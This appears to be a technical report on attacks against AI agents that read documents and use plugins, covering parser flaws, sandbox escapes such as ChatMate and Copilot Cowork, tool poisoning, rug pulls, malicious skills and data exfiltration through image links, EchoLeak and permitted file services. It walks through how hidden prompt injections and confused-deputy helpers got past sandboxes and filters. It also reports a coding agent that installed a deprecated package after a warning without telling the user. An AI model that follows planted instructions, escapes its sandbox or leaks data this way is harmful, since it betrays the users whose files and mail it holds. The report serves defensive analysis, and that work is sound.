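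XML lets a document's author define an entity, which is a short name that the parser replaces with other content. An external entity takes that content from outside the document, such as from a file on the parser's machine or a web address. The parser fetches it with its own permissions, so a stranger's document can make the parser read data that the stranger can't. Parsers can prevent this by refusing to follow external entities. CVE-2017-0199, a vulnerability in Office, was similar because the document contained only a reference and Office fetched the content.

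Allison (2025) announced a flaw in Tika, *CVE-2025-54988*, for the Apache project on 20 August 2025. A PDF with a crafted XFA form could make Tika read sensitive data or send requests to internal services and outside servers.

How much an attacker gains from this depends partly on who sees the result. If Tika copies a private file from the server into the extracted text, that text goes to the manager's agent, not to the supplier. But someone who uploads the PDF to a shared service and asks the agent for the PDF's contents could receive the private file directly. Requests to internal services can do damage even if the attacker sees no reply.

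The August notice named Tika's PDF module as the affected part and recommended version 3.2.2. The attack entered through the PDF module, but the faulty code was in Tika's core module, so anyone who updated only the PDF module was still vulnerable. Apache issued a corrected notice 15 weeks later, under a second CVE number for the same flaw. *CVE-2025-66516* (Allison, 2025) adds the core module to the list of affected parts. It also covers the older 1.x releases, which kept the PDF parser in a module with a different name.

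Apache rates the Tika vulnerability as critical. The official record, MITRE's *Apache Tika core, Apache Tika parsers, Apache Tika PDF parser module* (2025), includes a CISA assessment that noted a proof of concept but no active attacks.

A host can protect itself against flaws like this once they are public. TYPO3, a system for managing websites, has a Tika extension that refuses to extract text if the connected version of Tika is known to be vulnerable. An administrator can turn the check off, but the documentation advises against it.

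### Attachment names in Unstructured

Unstructured is an open-source library that prepares documents for language models. Its flaw, CVE-2025-64712, involved MSG files, the format in which Outlook saves an email with its attachments.

The library saved email attachments to disk under names chosen by the sender. A name can contain symbols that mean "the folder above", which can cause the library to save the file outside the intended folder. This is called path traversal. A safe program works out the full location before saving a file and blocks any location outside the intended folder.

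According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-64712*, a malicious email file could create or overwrite files anywhere on the system until version 0.18.18 of the parser fixed this. The attack only works where the parser's account has permission to write. Overwriting a program or settings file can be worse than destroying a document, because the machine may later run what the attacker wrote.

releasealert.dev's *CVE-2025-64712* lists a severity of 9.8 out of 10. That score overstates the risk for some users. Corgea's *Unstructured has Path Traversal via Malicious MSG Attachment*, a copy of the advisory, explains that the flaw affects only programs that have attachment processing turned on. A company that indexes its staff's mailboxes would probably want it on, since contracts usually arrive as attachments. CISA recorded no exploitation as of February 2026 but judged that attackers could automate the attack.

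Tika also had a medium-severity path traversal flaw in July 2026, according to stack.watch's *Recent Apache Tika Security Vulnerabilities*. It affected the parser for ISA-Tab, a format for describing biological experiments. An attacker must be able to place files in a particular directory, so the flaw is harder to exploit than one that an email attachment can trigger. A host that needs only Word files and PDFs can reduce its exposure by turning off the other parsers.

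### What the parser is allowed to do

Either flaw initially gives the attacker only the access the parser has. If the parser runs on a server that also holds the company's search index and the keys to its file storage, a single malicious PDF may expose both. If it runs on a machine that contains only the uploaded file and has no network connection, the attacker has much less to steal.

Apache Tika's *Security Model* warns that Tika is not "a security boundary", because it relies on many format libraries from other developers, and any of them may have undiscovered flaws. The Tika project also advises companies never to run it in the same process as a search system or anything else that has to stay available, and to set time and resource limits for every untrusted file. Running Tika in a separate process keeps a crash from spreading, but, as with Equation Editor, it doesn't by itself limit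 the program's permissions.

Companies often run Tika as a server that other programs send files to. This server doesn't check who is calling it, so the Apache Tika project recommends exposing it only to trusted programs on a trusted network.

Microsoft 365 Copilot had a safer setup. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) describes a copy of Tika inside the sandbox where Copilot runs model-written code. Tika ran under the same limited account as that code, and the researcher concluded that taking over Tika would have gained him nothing.

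Some hosts convert files with a complete office program that runs on a server without a screen. LibreOffice, one of the programs Li's Prism uses for rendering, can work this way. The untrusted file is then opened by a much larger program, which may handle fonts, images, embedded objects and links as well as text. Nobody is there to respond to a warning, so the administrator has to decide in advance whether macros may run and links may load. This concern is an inference from how office software works, not from a documented attack on an agent.

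### Why assistants run code on uploaded files

Language models write text well but are less reliable at long calculations. If the supplier sends a price list with 5,000 rows and the manager asks for the total, the model can write a short program that adds up the column, run it and read the answer. The program can also read any rows that the extractor left out. Copilot uses the same method to draw charts and create PDFs.

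The host has to treat this program as potentially hostile, because a document may have influenced the model that wrote it. A safety layer made Copilot decline code that seemed to be inspecting its surroundings. Code that did run used an account with few rights and couldn't access the internet, look up internet addresses or communicate with other Copilot sessions, even those of the same user.

The network block is especially important because it can limit the damage when other protections fail. Code that finds confidential prices in an uploaded file is much less useful to an attacker if it can't send them anywhere.

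### ChatMate

Ori Lahav, a researcher at the data security company Rubrik, found a way around these protections and named the attack ChatMate. His example used a Word file that looked like routine business correspondence but contained a hidden prompt injection. When a user uploaded the file and asked Copilot to fill in some details, Copilot ran the attacker's code in its sandbox.

The sandbox was a container, which separates a program from others on the same machine without giving it its own operating system. The most serious problem was in a service on the host machine. The service had full rights over the host but accepted requests from the container without checking who had sent them. It also had a path-traversal flaw, the same type of error as in Unstructured. Together, these flaws let code in the container take control of the host.

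Microsoft's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes the service as "not intended for unauthenticated access". Microsoft had blocked the container's internet access but not the host's, because the host needs a connection for tasks such as downloading software. Once the attacker controlled the host, the block on the container no longer restricted the attacker's internet access.

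Lahav first used this connection only to copy out files that a user had uploaded. He found the result a little underwhelming, because most of a person's mail and documents never enter the sandbox. But an attacker could also send requests through the sandbox to Copilot, which acted on them as if they came from the user. The attacker could read each answer and send another request, and Copilot answered using the victim's access to mail, files, calendar and chats. Rubrik calls this remote prompt execution.

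According to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出*, the victim saw only a harmless reply about the uploaded document.

ChatMate therefore needed both flawed software and a model that followed planted text, so repairing the host service was enough to break the chain. The repair didn't make Copilot any better at ignoring instructions in a program's output, which could matter again if someone finds another way to break out.

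Rubrik Zero Labs recorded a demonstration after Microsoft had fixed the flaws, so the video simulates the internet connection to the attacker. Rubrik says the rest is real. Microsoft's advisory independently confirms that code could escape from a container to the host, but it doesn't mention Copilot or control of a conversation. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and reported no known exploitation.

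Rubrik lists four affected products. Copilot's code interpreter was built on Azure Dynamic Sessions, which other companies can rent to run untrusted code. The vulnerable host service was also present in Azure Container Apps and Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS), which run applications in containers, though in AKS it was present only on machines with image streaming turned on. A company could therefore be exposed without using Copilot or any other AI product.

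From the host, Lahav tried to reach other customers' containers and found no other customers on the machine. An attacker therefore could not have used one escape to collect everyone's data, and would have had to get a malicious file or message to each victim's Copilot separately.

HeadTopics reports that Copilot customers didn't have to do anything because Microsoft made the fix on its own servers. AKS customers had to install an update.

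### The file-sync service in Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that works with the user's permissions across Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and connected plugins. It also runs code in a sandbox without internet access. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes how code in that sandbox could still communicate with an attacker's server.

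A file-sync service outside the sandbox moves files between the sandbox and the user's storage, so the agent can deliver finished files such as a comparison of two contracts. Code in the sandbox could give the service any web address as the location of a file to move. The service then contacted that address from outside the sandbox, where there was internet access, so an attacker could send commands into the sandbox and receive the results.

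PromptArmor's demonstration closely resembles the purchasing manager's task. A user asks the agent to check contract.docx against proposal.docx, using a skill found online that contains a malicious script. The script produces a real comparison while also contacting the attacker. Pressing the stop button didn't end the attack, because background programs in the sandbox kept running after the agent's turn ended. PromptArmor notes that a prompt injection could have led to the same result without a malicious skill.

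Code in Cowork's sandbox could also call the agent's tools directly, including those that read the user's mail. In ChatMate, the attacker could reach the mailbox only through the model, so the model could still have protected it by refusing. Cowork depended more on the network block to protect the user's mail, because code in the sandbox already had access to the mailbox.

### Helpers that trust the sandbox

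In both attacks, hostile code inside the sandbox used a helper program outside it that had access the code lacked. Each helper was a confused deputy, meaning the code tricked it into misusing that access.

| | ChatMate | Copilot Cowork |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | A service on the host machine | A file-sync service |
| What it failed to check | Who sent the request, and where it would write | Which web address it would contact |
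| What it gave the attacker | Control of the host and its internet connection | Requests to outside servers |
| Reported to Microsoft | 10 February 2026 | 24 June 2026 |
| Repaired | 19 March (excess rights inside the sandbox) and mid-April (host escape) | Confirmed 19 August |

A sandbox almost always needs helpers outside it to deliver the manager's files, start the program and collect its output. Blocking the sandbox's own network connections doesn't stop a helper from making a connection when code in the sandbox requests one. Tika's external-entity flaw was similar, except that the request came from a document rather than from running code.

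The right fix depends on whether the sandbox needs the helper. Lahav told reporters that Copilot's sandbox had a larger attack surface than it needed, meaning the code inside could reach too many things. Cutting off access to the host service would have prevented his escape. That wouldn't work for Cowork, because its sync service has a legitimate use. Requiring the sandbox to identify itself wouldn't be enough either, because the hostile code runs in the same sandbox as the legitimate code. The service would have to limit what it does for any code in the sandbox, for example by contacting only Microsoft's own storage.

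OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had a related flaw that didn't involve a network service. GCVE's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026) records that, in versions before 2026.3.1, a session inside a sandbox could start another session under an agent that had no sandbox. The new session didn't inherit the old one's restrictions, so code in the sandbox could use it to escape them.

Flaws in the operating system can also defeat a sandbox. In July 2026, the security company Accomplish AI used a known Linux flaw to show that Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its virtual machine and reach files across a user's Mac. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the findings but did not issue a direct fix, though a later version runs in the cloud by default.

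## What goes wrong when agents use third-party plugins, skills and connectors?

A hostile plugin is better placed to do harm than a hostile file because the user has installed it and expects the agent to use it. If the purchasing manager adds a mail connector, an attacker may exploit its tool descriptions, the code that runs on her laptop or the maker's server, or the results it returns to the model's context.

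### Poisoned tool descriptions

A model is supposed to use a tool's description to decide when to call the tool and what to put in each argument. In tool poisoning, a tool's name, description or arguments contain instructions that serve an attacker. For example, the description of the connector's sending tool might include an instruction to copy every message to an archive address that belongs to the attacker. This instruction looks like an ordinary usage note, and the model reads it whenever the host loads the list of tools.

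A poisoned tool can do damage through another tool, because the model has both tools' descriptions in the same context. For example, a currency converter's description can include instructions for how the model should use the mail connector.

Researchers have demonstrated tool poisoning since 2025, but it is hard to tell how common it is. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) took a snapshot of the official public registry of MCP servers in August 2026 and obtained source code for 14,353 of the 21,643 servers listed. A scanner searched their tool definitions for typical signs of poisoning, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions or to hide an action from the user, and found no cases.

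When a search finds nothing among $n$ servers, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that Kraishan used is

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}, \qquad z \approx 1.96$$

For 14,353 servers, the upper limit is about 0.027%. But the scanner could check only the tool definitions it recovered from source code, which it did for 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories (project folders) that Kraishan downloaded. Using only those repositories raises the limit to about 0.09%. The formula also accounts only for chance, not for text that the scanner can't recognise, and the scanner would probably have missed the sentence about the archive address.

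*Exposed by Design* (2026) gives a very different figure. It reports tool poisoning in 47 of the 414 servers audited (11%), all of them running on the open internet in July 2026. The two studies covered different servers and detected poisoning differently, so neither figure can be used to correct the other. Automated findings also need checking. Kraishan manually reviewed 294 of the scanner's findings about other weaknesses, and only 56% were real.

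### Tools that change after approval

A plugin can also become malicious after it has been approved, which security researchers call a rug pull. The manager might approve the mail connector and use it safely for a month before its maker, or someone who has taken over the maker's account, changes what it does.

*ETDI* (2025) explains that the original approval usually still counts after a tool changes because hosts typically link it to the tool's name or version and don't check the full definition again before each call. If the name stays the same, the host doesn't ask for approval again. According to *MCP-38* (2026), the programs that connect to MCP servers don't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

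A host could store a hash of the approved definition, a short value that changes if any part of the text does, and ask the user to approve it again whenever the hash differs. This would detect a changed description, but not a change to the tool's code that leaves the description the same. *ETDI* gives the example of a tool that asks only to access the internet and change the desktop wallpaper. Its provider could later change the code on the provider's server without changing the definition on the user's machine.

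An approval can also cover too much from the start. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* describes a test by OX Security, a software security vendor. A malicious server asked Claude Code for a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then obtained a sensitive file without another permission prompt. Anthropic replied that "always allow" is documented to work this way. OX used Haiku 3.5, an old model. A newer model might refuse the second request, but the permission would still cover it.

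Several studies have measured how often servers change. Kraishan compared the published versions of each server in the registry. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the same registry for 89 days, ending in late July 2026. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) covers changes to the tools themselves.

| Study | What changed | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Description, packages or address, between versions | 51% | 8,900 servers with several versions |
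| Kraishan | Server address moved to a different host | 4.2% | The same 8,900 |
| Bharti | Any part of the registry entry, within 30 days | 11.9% | Servers listed at the start |
| Bharti | Registry description, within 30 days | 3.3% | Servers listed at the start |
| *MCPEvol-Bench* | Tool modified or dropped by the latest version | 54.6% | Initial tools |

Kraishan's 51% excludes every server with only one version, so it isn't directly comparable to Bharti's 11.9%. Across the whole registry, Kraishan's figure is about 21%, which is reasonably close to Bharti's finding that about a quarter of servers changed at some point during the 89 days.

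Neither study could detect a rug pull like the one in the manager's connector. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, and the "description" that Bharti tracked is a summary of at most 100 characters, not the text the model uses to choose a tool. *MCPEvol-Bench* comes closer to detecting one, but most of the changes it counts are probably ordinary maintenance. Kraishan likewise assumes that most of the 370 servers that moved to a different host did so for routine reasons. These routine changes make a simple rule hard to design, because a host application that asked for approval after every change would show people so many prompts that they might stop reading them.

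Someone else can take over a tool without its maker's involvement. OX checked 5,095 host names used by MCP servers and found that more than 2% no longer worked. Some were available to buy, so a buyer could receive requests from agents that still had the old address.

### Tools offered by websites

WebMCP lets a website offer tools to an agent in the visitor's browser. The supplier's site could offer a tool for checking prices, and the manager's agent could use it without her installing anything. Developers can join a trial of WebMCP that began with Chrome 149, according to Google's documentation site, Chrome for Developers (2026). Agents in the browser may act while the user is logged in to a site, so a misused tool can have real consequences.

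Chrome for Developers' guidance for agent builders, published on 9 June 2026, distinguishes two attacks. In a *malicious manifest*, the site's own tool definitions contain hidden instructions, which is tool poisoning without an installation step. In a *contaminated output*, a legitimate site's tool returns text someone else wrote, such as a customer's comment. The second attack works the same way as the stranger's email that reaches the manager's agent through a working mail connector.

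Google advises agent builders to reject overlong results, limit which sites the agent can contact during a task, and ask the user to confirm actions. It also recommends marking untrusted text so that the model can treat it as data, and using separate models to check text and planned tool calls. Google acknowledges that none of these measures can guarantee safety inside the model.

In a companion guide for websites, updated on 1 September, Chrome for Developers asks sites to label their tools. Separate labels mark results that contain untrusted text, tools that only read data, and actions with serious consequences, such as payments. These labels should help with contaminated outputs, because an honest site has a reason to use them correctly.

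Protections that rely on tool labels are much weaker against a malicious manifest, because the attacker also writes the labels. Google tells agents to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or label clearly indicates otherwise. A hostile site could label a tool read-only even though it places orders. CVE-2026-21509, a flaw in Office, involved a similar mistake of trusting information an attacker could control.

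### When one plugin's results control another

The danger of a plugin's results was already clear with the first ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI introduced in March 2023. That May, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated that a web page fetched by one plugin could make ChatGPT call another plugin with access to the user's email. He called this cross-plugin request forgery, after an older attack in which one website makes the browser send a request to another site where the user is logged in. Both plugins worked as intended, but the mail plugin received a normal request from ChatGPT and had no way to detect that it had started with a stranger's web page.

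OpenAI replaced these plugins in 2024 with custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. A GPT's builder chose its outside connections in advance and could mark an action as consequential, so that ChatGPT asked the user before carrying it out. Later agents kept such confirmations but also let users combine plugins from many makers in one conversation, so one plugin's results can still influence calls to another.

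Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes a more recent case, ContextCrush. A developer asked the code editor Cursor for help, and its agent fetched documentation from a library where an attacker had planted instructions. The agent then read local files and copied their contents into a GitHub issue that the attacker controlled. According to Noma Security, which did the analysis, half of the MCP servers that can communicate externally also take in untrusted text and can access sensitive data. An attacker who exploits such a server may not need a second plugin.

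### The flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Some plugins fail because of ordinary programming errors. Anthropic published an MCP server for Git, a program that tracks changes to files, as an example for other developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* describes three flaws that the security company Cyata found in the server: CVE-2025-68143, CVE-2025-68144 and CVE-2025-68145.

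The server was configured to use a specific repository, but it didn't properly check that later requests stayed within it. An agent could therefore direct Git to any folder on the machine. The server also passed some of the model's arguments to Git without checking them, which let an attacker overwrite files. Other requests could delete files or load private ones into the model's context.

An attacker only needed to get the agent to read text they had written, such as a README file, and didn't need an account or access to the machine. The flaws could be exploited in default installations. Anthropic accepted Cyata's reports in September 2025 and released fixes that December.

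The consequences were worse if the user had also installed a filesystem server, which lets an agent read and write files. Git reads settings from some files in a repository, and these settings can make it start other programs. That is reasonable when the same person controls the repository's location and contents. But the flawed Git server let an attacker influence the location, and the filesystem server could supply the contents, so together they allowed the attacker to run code.

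More generally, let $R(S)$ be everything an attacker can do through a set of servers $S$. Then

$$R(A \cup B) \supseteq R(A) \cup R(B)$$

and the left side can be strictly larger, as it was here. Someone who reviews each server separately can miss the difference. An agent with ten servers has 45 possible pairs, before counting larger combinations. Cyata accordingly advised users to review how they combine servers as well as installing the update.

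### The dispute over starting local servers

A host starts a local MCP server by running a command from its settings, then exchanges messages with the server through the program's standard input and output, a method called STDIO. Anthropic's official software kits for MCP run whatever command they receive. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the host gets an error message only after the command has run. Similarly, Windows ran the start-up code of COM components before it could check them.

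GPT Researcher, an AI agent, let users supply the command for their own MCP server. The command ran on the machine hosting GPT Researcher, so anyone who could supply one could take control of that machine. OX Security discovered the flaw in GPT Researcher, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. In April 2026, OX's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a "critical, systemic vulnerability".

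Anthropic replied that this was expected behaviour, not a valid vulnerability, because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". It later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO adapters, and maintained that developers are responsible for securing their own code.

Anthropic's answer is reasonable for someone who changes the settings on her own laptop, because the setting exists to start a program and she could have started that program herself. The answer is much less convincing for GPT Researcher, where the person who supplies the command might not own the machine.

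The answer also assumes that a coding agent will ask the user before changing the settings. Хакер's *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называю ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026) describes a class of attacks in which a prompt injection altered the MCP settings of coding tools without the user clicking anything. OX included Windsurf, Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot in this class. Only Windsurf's flaw received a CVE number, because the other vendors considered the issue already known.

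OX wanted Anthropic to fix the official kits. *「MCPにシステム的な脆弱性」とセキュリティ企業が指摘 Anthropicは仕様として修正を拒否* (三木, 2026) explains that Anthropic could restrict the kits to running only servers declared in a manifest, or only commands on an approved list. Every project built on the kits would then benefit. Anthropic refused, arguing that the existing design was a safe default and that developers should check their inputs.

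OX's own research weakens the case for an approved list. Upsonic and Flowise already had such lists, and OX bypassed both through the arguments of permitted commands. An approved list has to include the programs that normally start MCP servers, which can also run many other things. A manifest would be stricter, but someone would have to decide which manifests to trust. When OX submitted a harmless test server to 11 MCP marketplaces, nine accepted it.

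OX has a better argument about who can realistically prevent these attacks. SecurityWeek quotes OX's complaint that the design puts "the entire burden of security on the downstream developer". OX found ten vulnerabilities in popular projects, which suggests that many developers don't add the necessary checks. A safer default in the kits would protect some of these developers, even if determined attackers could sometimes get around it.

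The scale of the problem is less clear. OX's figures of 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers measure how widely the affected software is used, not how many machines would accept a stranger's command. 三木 had found no other expert making the same claim by 17 April. OX also has a commercial interest in the threat, but other projects did confirm and patch vulnerabilities.

### Abandoned servers and changing dependencies

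A fix for an MCP server protects only the people who install it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports that Glow Labs found four serious flaws in old Anthropic reference servers, whose repository Anthropic archived in May 2025. The worst was in a server that lets an agent control a web browser through a program called Puppeteer. A prompt injection could make the server start a different program instead of the browser, even though the developer had approved only web browsing.

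The maintainers won't fix these flaws, but coding agents still install the servers. When a developer asks for an MCP server without naming a package, the agent may choose one from its training data. This appeared to explain 98% of the sessions Glow reviewed. Glow looked only at sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an outdated server, so the figure doesn't show how often agents make this mistake. In one session, the agent checked the package, received a deprecation notice, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

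Keeping a plugin at one approved version may not keep its code the same, because the other packages it relies on, called dependencies, can change while its version number doesn't. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports an example from the security company Corelight. One of Corelight's MCP servers was set to use a fixed release, but over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed versions, including the one that handled encryption.

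The program that started the server had ignored the project's list of exact dependencies and downloaded whatever versions were current. An attacker who took over one of those packages for a few hours could have got code into a server that the company had never updated. Corelight found that the recommended installation for 23 of 35 MCP servers could fetch new dependencies this way. The sample came from two vendors' catalogues and Corelight's own lab, so the proportion isn't a good estimate for all servers.

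Corelight then locked every dependency of five servers to a specific version. Over two weeks the servers started 457 times, and their packages never changed. But locked packages miss security updates. On one server, 40 packages were already older than the versions a fresh installation would have used, so someone still has to review and update them.

### Why skills are hard to inspect

Skills cause a different problem because much of a skill is text containing instructions for the model. If the manager's agent calls a mail tool, her company can log the recipient, the message and the result. If the agent loads a skill for reviewing contracts, the company can log that it did so, but not which sentence in the skill led to an email ten steps later. Noma points out that the text's effect also depends on the rest of the conversation. The same instruction might do nothing when the agent summarises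 a contract but cause harm when it sends one.

Noma sees one advantage in skills over MCP servers. Skills are usually static files that someone has to update by hand, while an MCP server set to use the latest version can change every time the agent starts it. A company can therefore read a skill once and keep that copy.

This advantage disappears if the skill's instructions tell the agent to download something else, because the attacker can change the downloaded code without changing the skill that the company reviewed. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that downloading and running outside code was the most common technique in malicious skills.

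Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026. They first searched the instructions and scripts for suspicious patterns, partly with a language model, and flagged 4,287 skills. They then ran these in isolated containers with fake passwords and keys, where 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed each of those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. The registries removed all 157 after the team reported them.

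The true number is probably higher. The researchers checked a sample of 413 flagged but unconfirmed skills and found that 1.9% were attacks their tests had missed. If the rest were similar, there would be about 80 more, raising the share to about 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code that runs only under certain conditions and did not run during the 60-second test, so its purpose is less certain.

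One malicious skill for handling email secretly sent the attacker a copy of every message. One attacker was responsible for more than half of the 157 malicious skills, mostly by imitating known brands, so the total reflects that campaign more than the number of people who write malicious skills.

The researchers found 632 harmful elements in these skills, 84% of them in the instruction file rather than in scripts. Attempts to manipulate the agent or extract data through its instructions made up only 33%, so most of the harmful elements in instruction files were not prompt injections. An instruction file can also contain commands and download links, which a scanner that checks only script files would miss.

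### OX Security's study of 542,207 components

In a later and much larger study, *Plug and Pray* (summarised by Infosecurity Magazine), OX analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including MCP servers, skills, and packages from the software libraries npm and PyPI. Among the *flagged* MCP servers, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% had code that ran during installation or when another program loaded it. Among the flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 0% had code that ran in those ways, and 44% contained instructions for agents to send data out.

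These percentages don't apply to all 542,207 components. To get from flagged skills to all skills, one also needs to know how many OX flagged:

$$P(\text{flagged and injection}) = P(\text{flagged}) \times P(\text{injection} \mid \text{flagged})$$

Infosecurity Magazine doesn't give the number of skills OX flagged. If OX flagged 4.4% of skills, as Liu, Chen and colleagues did in their first search, then 26% of flagged skills would be about 1.1% of all skills. If OX flagged only 0.16%, the share Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious, it would be about 0.04% of all skills. The figures support OX's claim that attackers now use instructions as well as code, but they don't show that a quarter of all skills are dangerous.

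The magazine also reports that 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure controlled by their publishers, so outsiders couldn't check which code was running. It doesn't make clear whether this refers to all servers or only to flagged ones. A third figure, 82%, almost certainly refers to flagged servers, because it is the share that were malicious in the first version OX observed. If OX's classification is right, most of these servers didn't turn malicious while OX was watching, so a host that only warned users about changes would miss most of them.

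## How does private data leave through what the agent displays or sends?

Many of the skills OX flagged contained instructions for agents to send data out. An agent can do this just by displaying an answer, even if it has no tool for sending data.

A chat answer usually includes an image by giving its address, and the viewer's software requests the image from the server at that address. The server receives the whole address, including any text after the site's name. If planted text gets the model to write an address on the attacker's server that ends with the contract price, the purchasing manager's browser sends the price there when it tries to load the image, and she may notice only a broken picture.

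An ordinary link can carry data in the same way, but normally the user has to click it. Some chat and mail programs automatically fetch the linked page to show a preview, which sends the data without a click.

An address can hold only a limited amount of text. If each character is one of 64 possibilities, an address with $L$ free characters carries

$$L \log_2 64 = 6L \text{ bits}$$

so 2,000 characters carry 1,500 bytes, or roughly 250 words. That is too little for a contract but plenty for a price, a password or a link that lets anyone download the contract.

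### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data ($D$), exposure to untrusted content ($U$) and a way to communicate externally ($C$). This kind of theft requires all three:

$$\text{theft} \Rightarrow D \land U \land C$$

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content that can carry the attacker's instructions, and has a way for the data to get out. If there is no way out, the model may still follow the attacker's instructions, but the data won't leave.

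Having all three capabilities doesn't guarantee theft, since the model may ignore planted text. Removing one stops theft but not other kinds of damage. Copilot halved the figures in Måløy's reports, for example, without sending anything to an attacker.

Removing any of the three is often hard. The manager's mail connector lets her agent read private messages, read messages from strangers and send mail. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public comments from anyone, open private projects and publish proposed changes.

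Willison also lists 14 earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. That is probably the least disruptive fix, because an office assistant that can't read private files or outside documents isn't much use. But it only works for routes the vendor knows about and controls, so it does little for people who combine tools from different makers.

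### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let private data leave by a route that Microsoft had tried to block. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it that June. Reddy and Gujral (2025) analyse the attack in *EchoLeak*, working from Aim Labs' disclosure.

In one attack on Copilot, the attacker sent an employee an email that looked like normal business correspondence. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal information. The email's instructions then made Copilot put confidential details into an image address in its answer. People call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click a link.

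Three controls failed to stop the attack. Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection missed the instructions, which read like a request to the human recipient. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed one common way of writing them. The third control was a content security policy (CSP), which limits the domains from which the browser may load a page's images and other content.

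The CSP blocked requests to the attacker's server but allowed requests to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside images for link previews. SC Media quotes a Microsoft employee describing the service as a proxy, a program that makes requests on behalf of another. The attack made the browser request the image from this service, which then contacted the attacker's server. The browser enforced the policy correctly, but the Teams service acted as a confused deputy.

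Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to act, and it reported no evidence of real attacks. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. They add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Such an option keeps out untrusted content instead of blocking a way for data to leave, but Copilot may then miss a message the user needs.

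Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral's claim that it was the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system therefore seems too strong. Its route through a trusted Microsoft domain was more distinctive.

### Claude Cowork's permitted file service

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. When Anthropic released it as a research preview in January 2026, the virtual machine that ran its code could contact only a short list of domains. Willison (2026) explains that the list included the domain of Anthropic's own API, which offers file storage.

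PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared two days after Cowork's release. In its demonstration, a user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property files, then uploaded a Word document that posed as a skill. Hidden text in the document made Cowork upload one of the files to Anthropic's file service. The text also supplied an access key for the attacker's account, so the file went there instead of to the user's account. Cowork never asked for approval during the demonstration.

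PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In another test with a different document, the more resistant Opus 4.5 leaked customer records through the same service. Both models can fail, but PromptArmor gives no success rates.

Johann Rehberger, who demonstrated the 2023 attack on ChatGPT plugins, had reported the weakness before Cowork existed. PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged his report but didn't fix the problem. When Cowork came out, Anthropic warned users to watch for suspicious actions and not to give Cowork access to sensitive local files. Willison objected that it was unfair to expect this of non-programmers. His objection is especially convincing here, because even a user who inspected the request would have seen it going to Anthropic, which she already trusted with her files.

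*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Anthropic planned to change how the virtual machine interacted with the file service. Rentier Digital's *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files* says a mid-February update partly fixed the problem, but it is a personal blog post and therefore weaker evidence than a notice from Anthropic would be.

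### Why permitted domains aren't enough

A domain list allows a request $r$ if its destination is in the permitted set $A$. The manager's data is safe only if everyone who receives it is in $T$, the set of people entitled to it:

$$\text{domain}(r) \in A \quad\text{does not imply}\quad \text{recipients}(r) \subseteq T$$

The first condition guarantees the second only if no permitted domain can pass the data to anyone outside $T$. A company's internal file server might meet that requirement, but a public storage service doesn't, because the user's account and the attacker's account share a domain. Permitting a service that fetches any address effectively permits the whole internet.

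Large, familiar services are therefore risky entries on such a list, but people also need them most for legitimate work. In the security company Trend Micro's report *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, Park warns that attackers can use well-known or compromised domains to get past URL filters.

A better rule would also check what the request does at the permitted domain. For a file service, the host could keep the user's key outside the sandbox, add it to each upload and reject any upload that has a different key. The agent could still store files, but only in the user's own account. A preview service could refuse to fetch addresses written by a model. These rules take more work than a domain list because someone has to understand what each permitted service can do.

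### Copilot Cowork and messages to oneself

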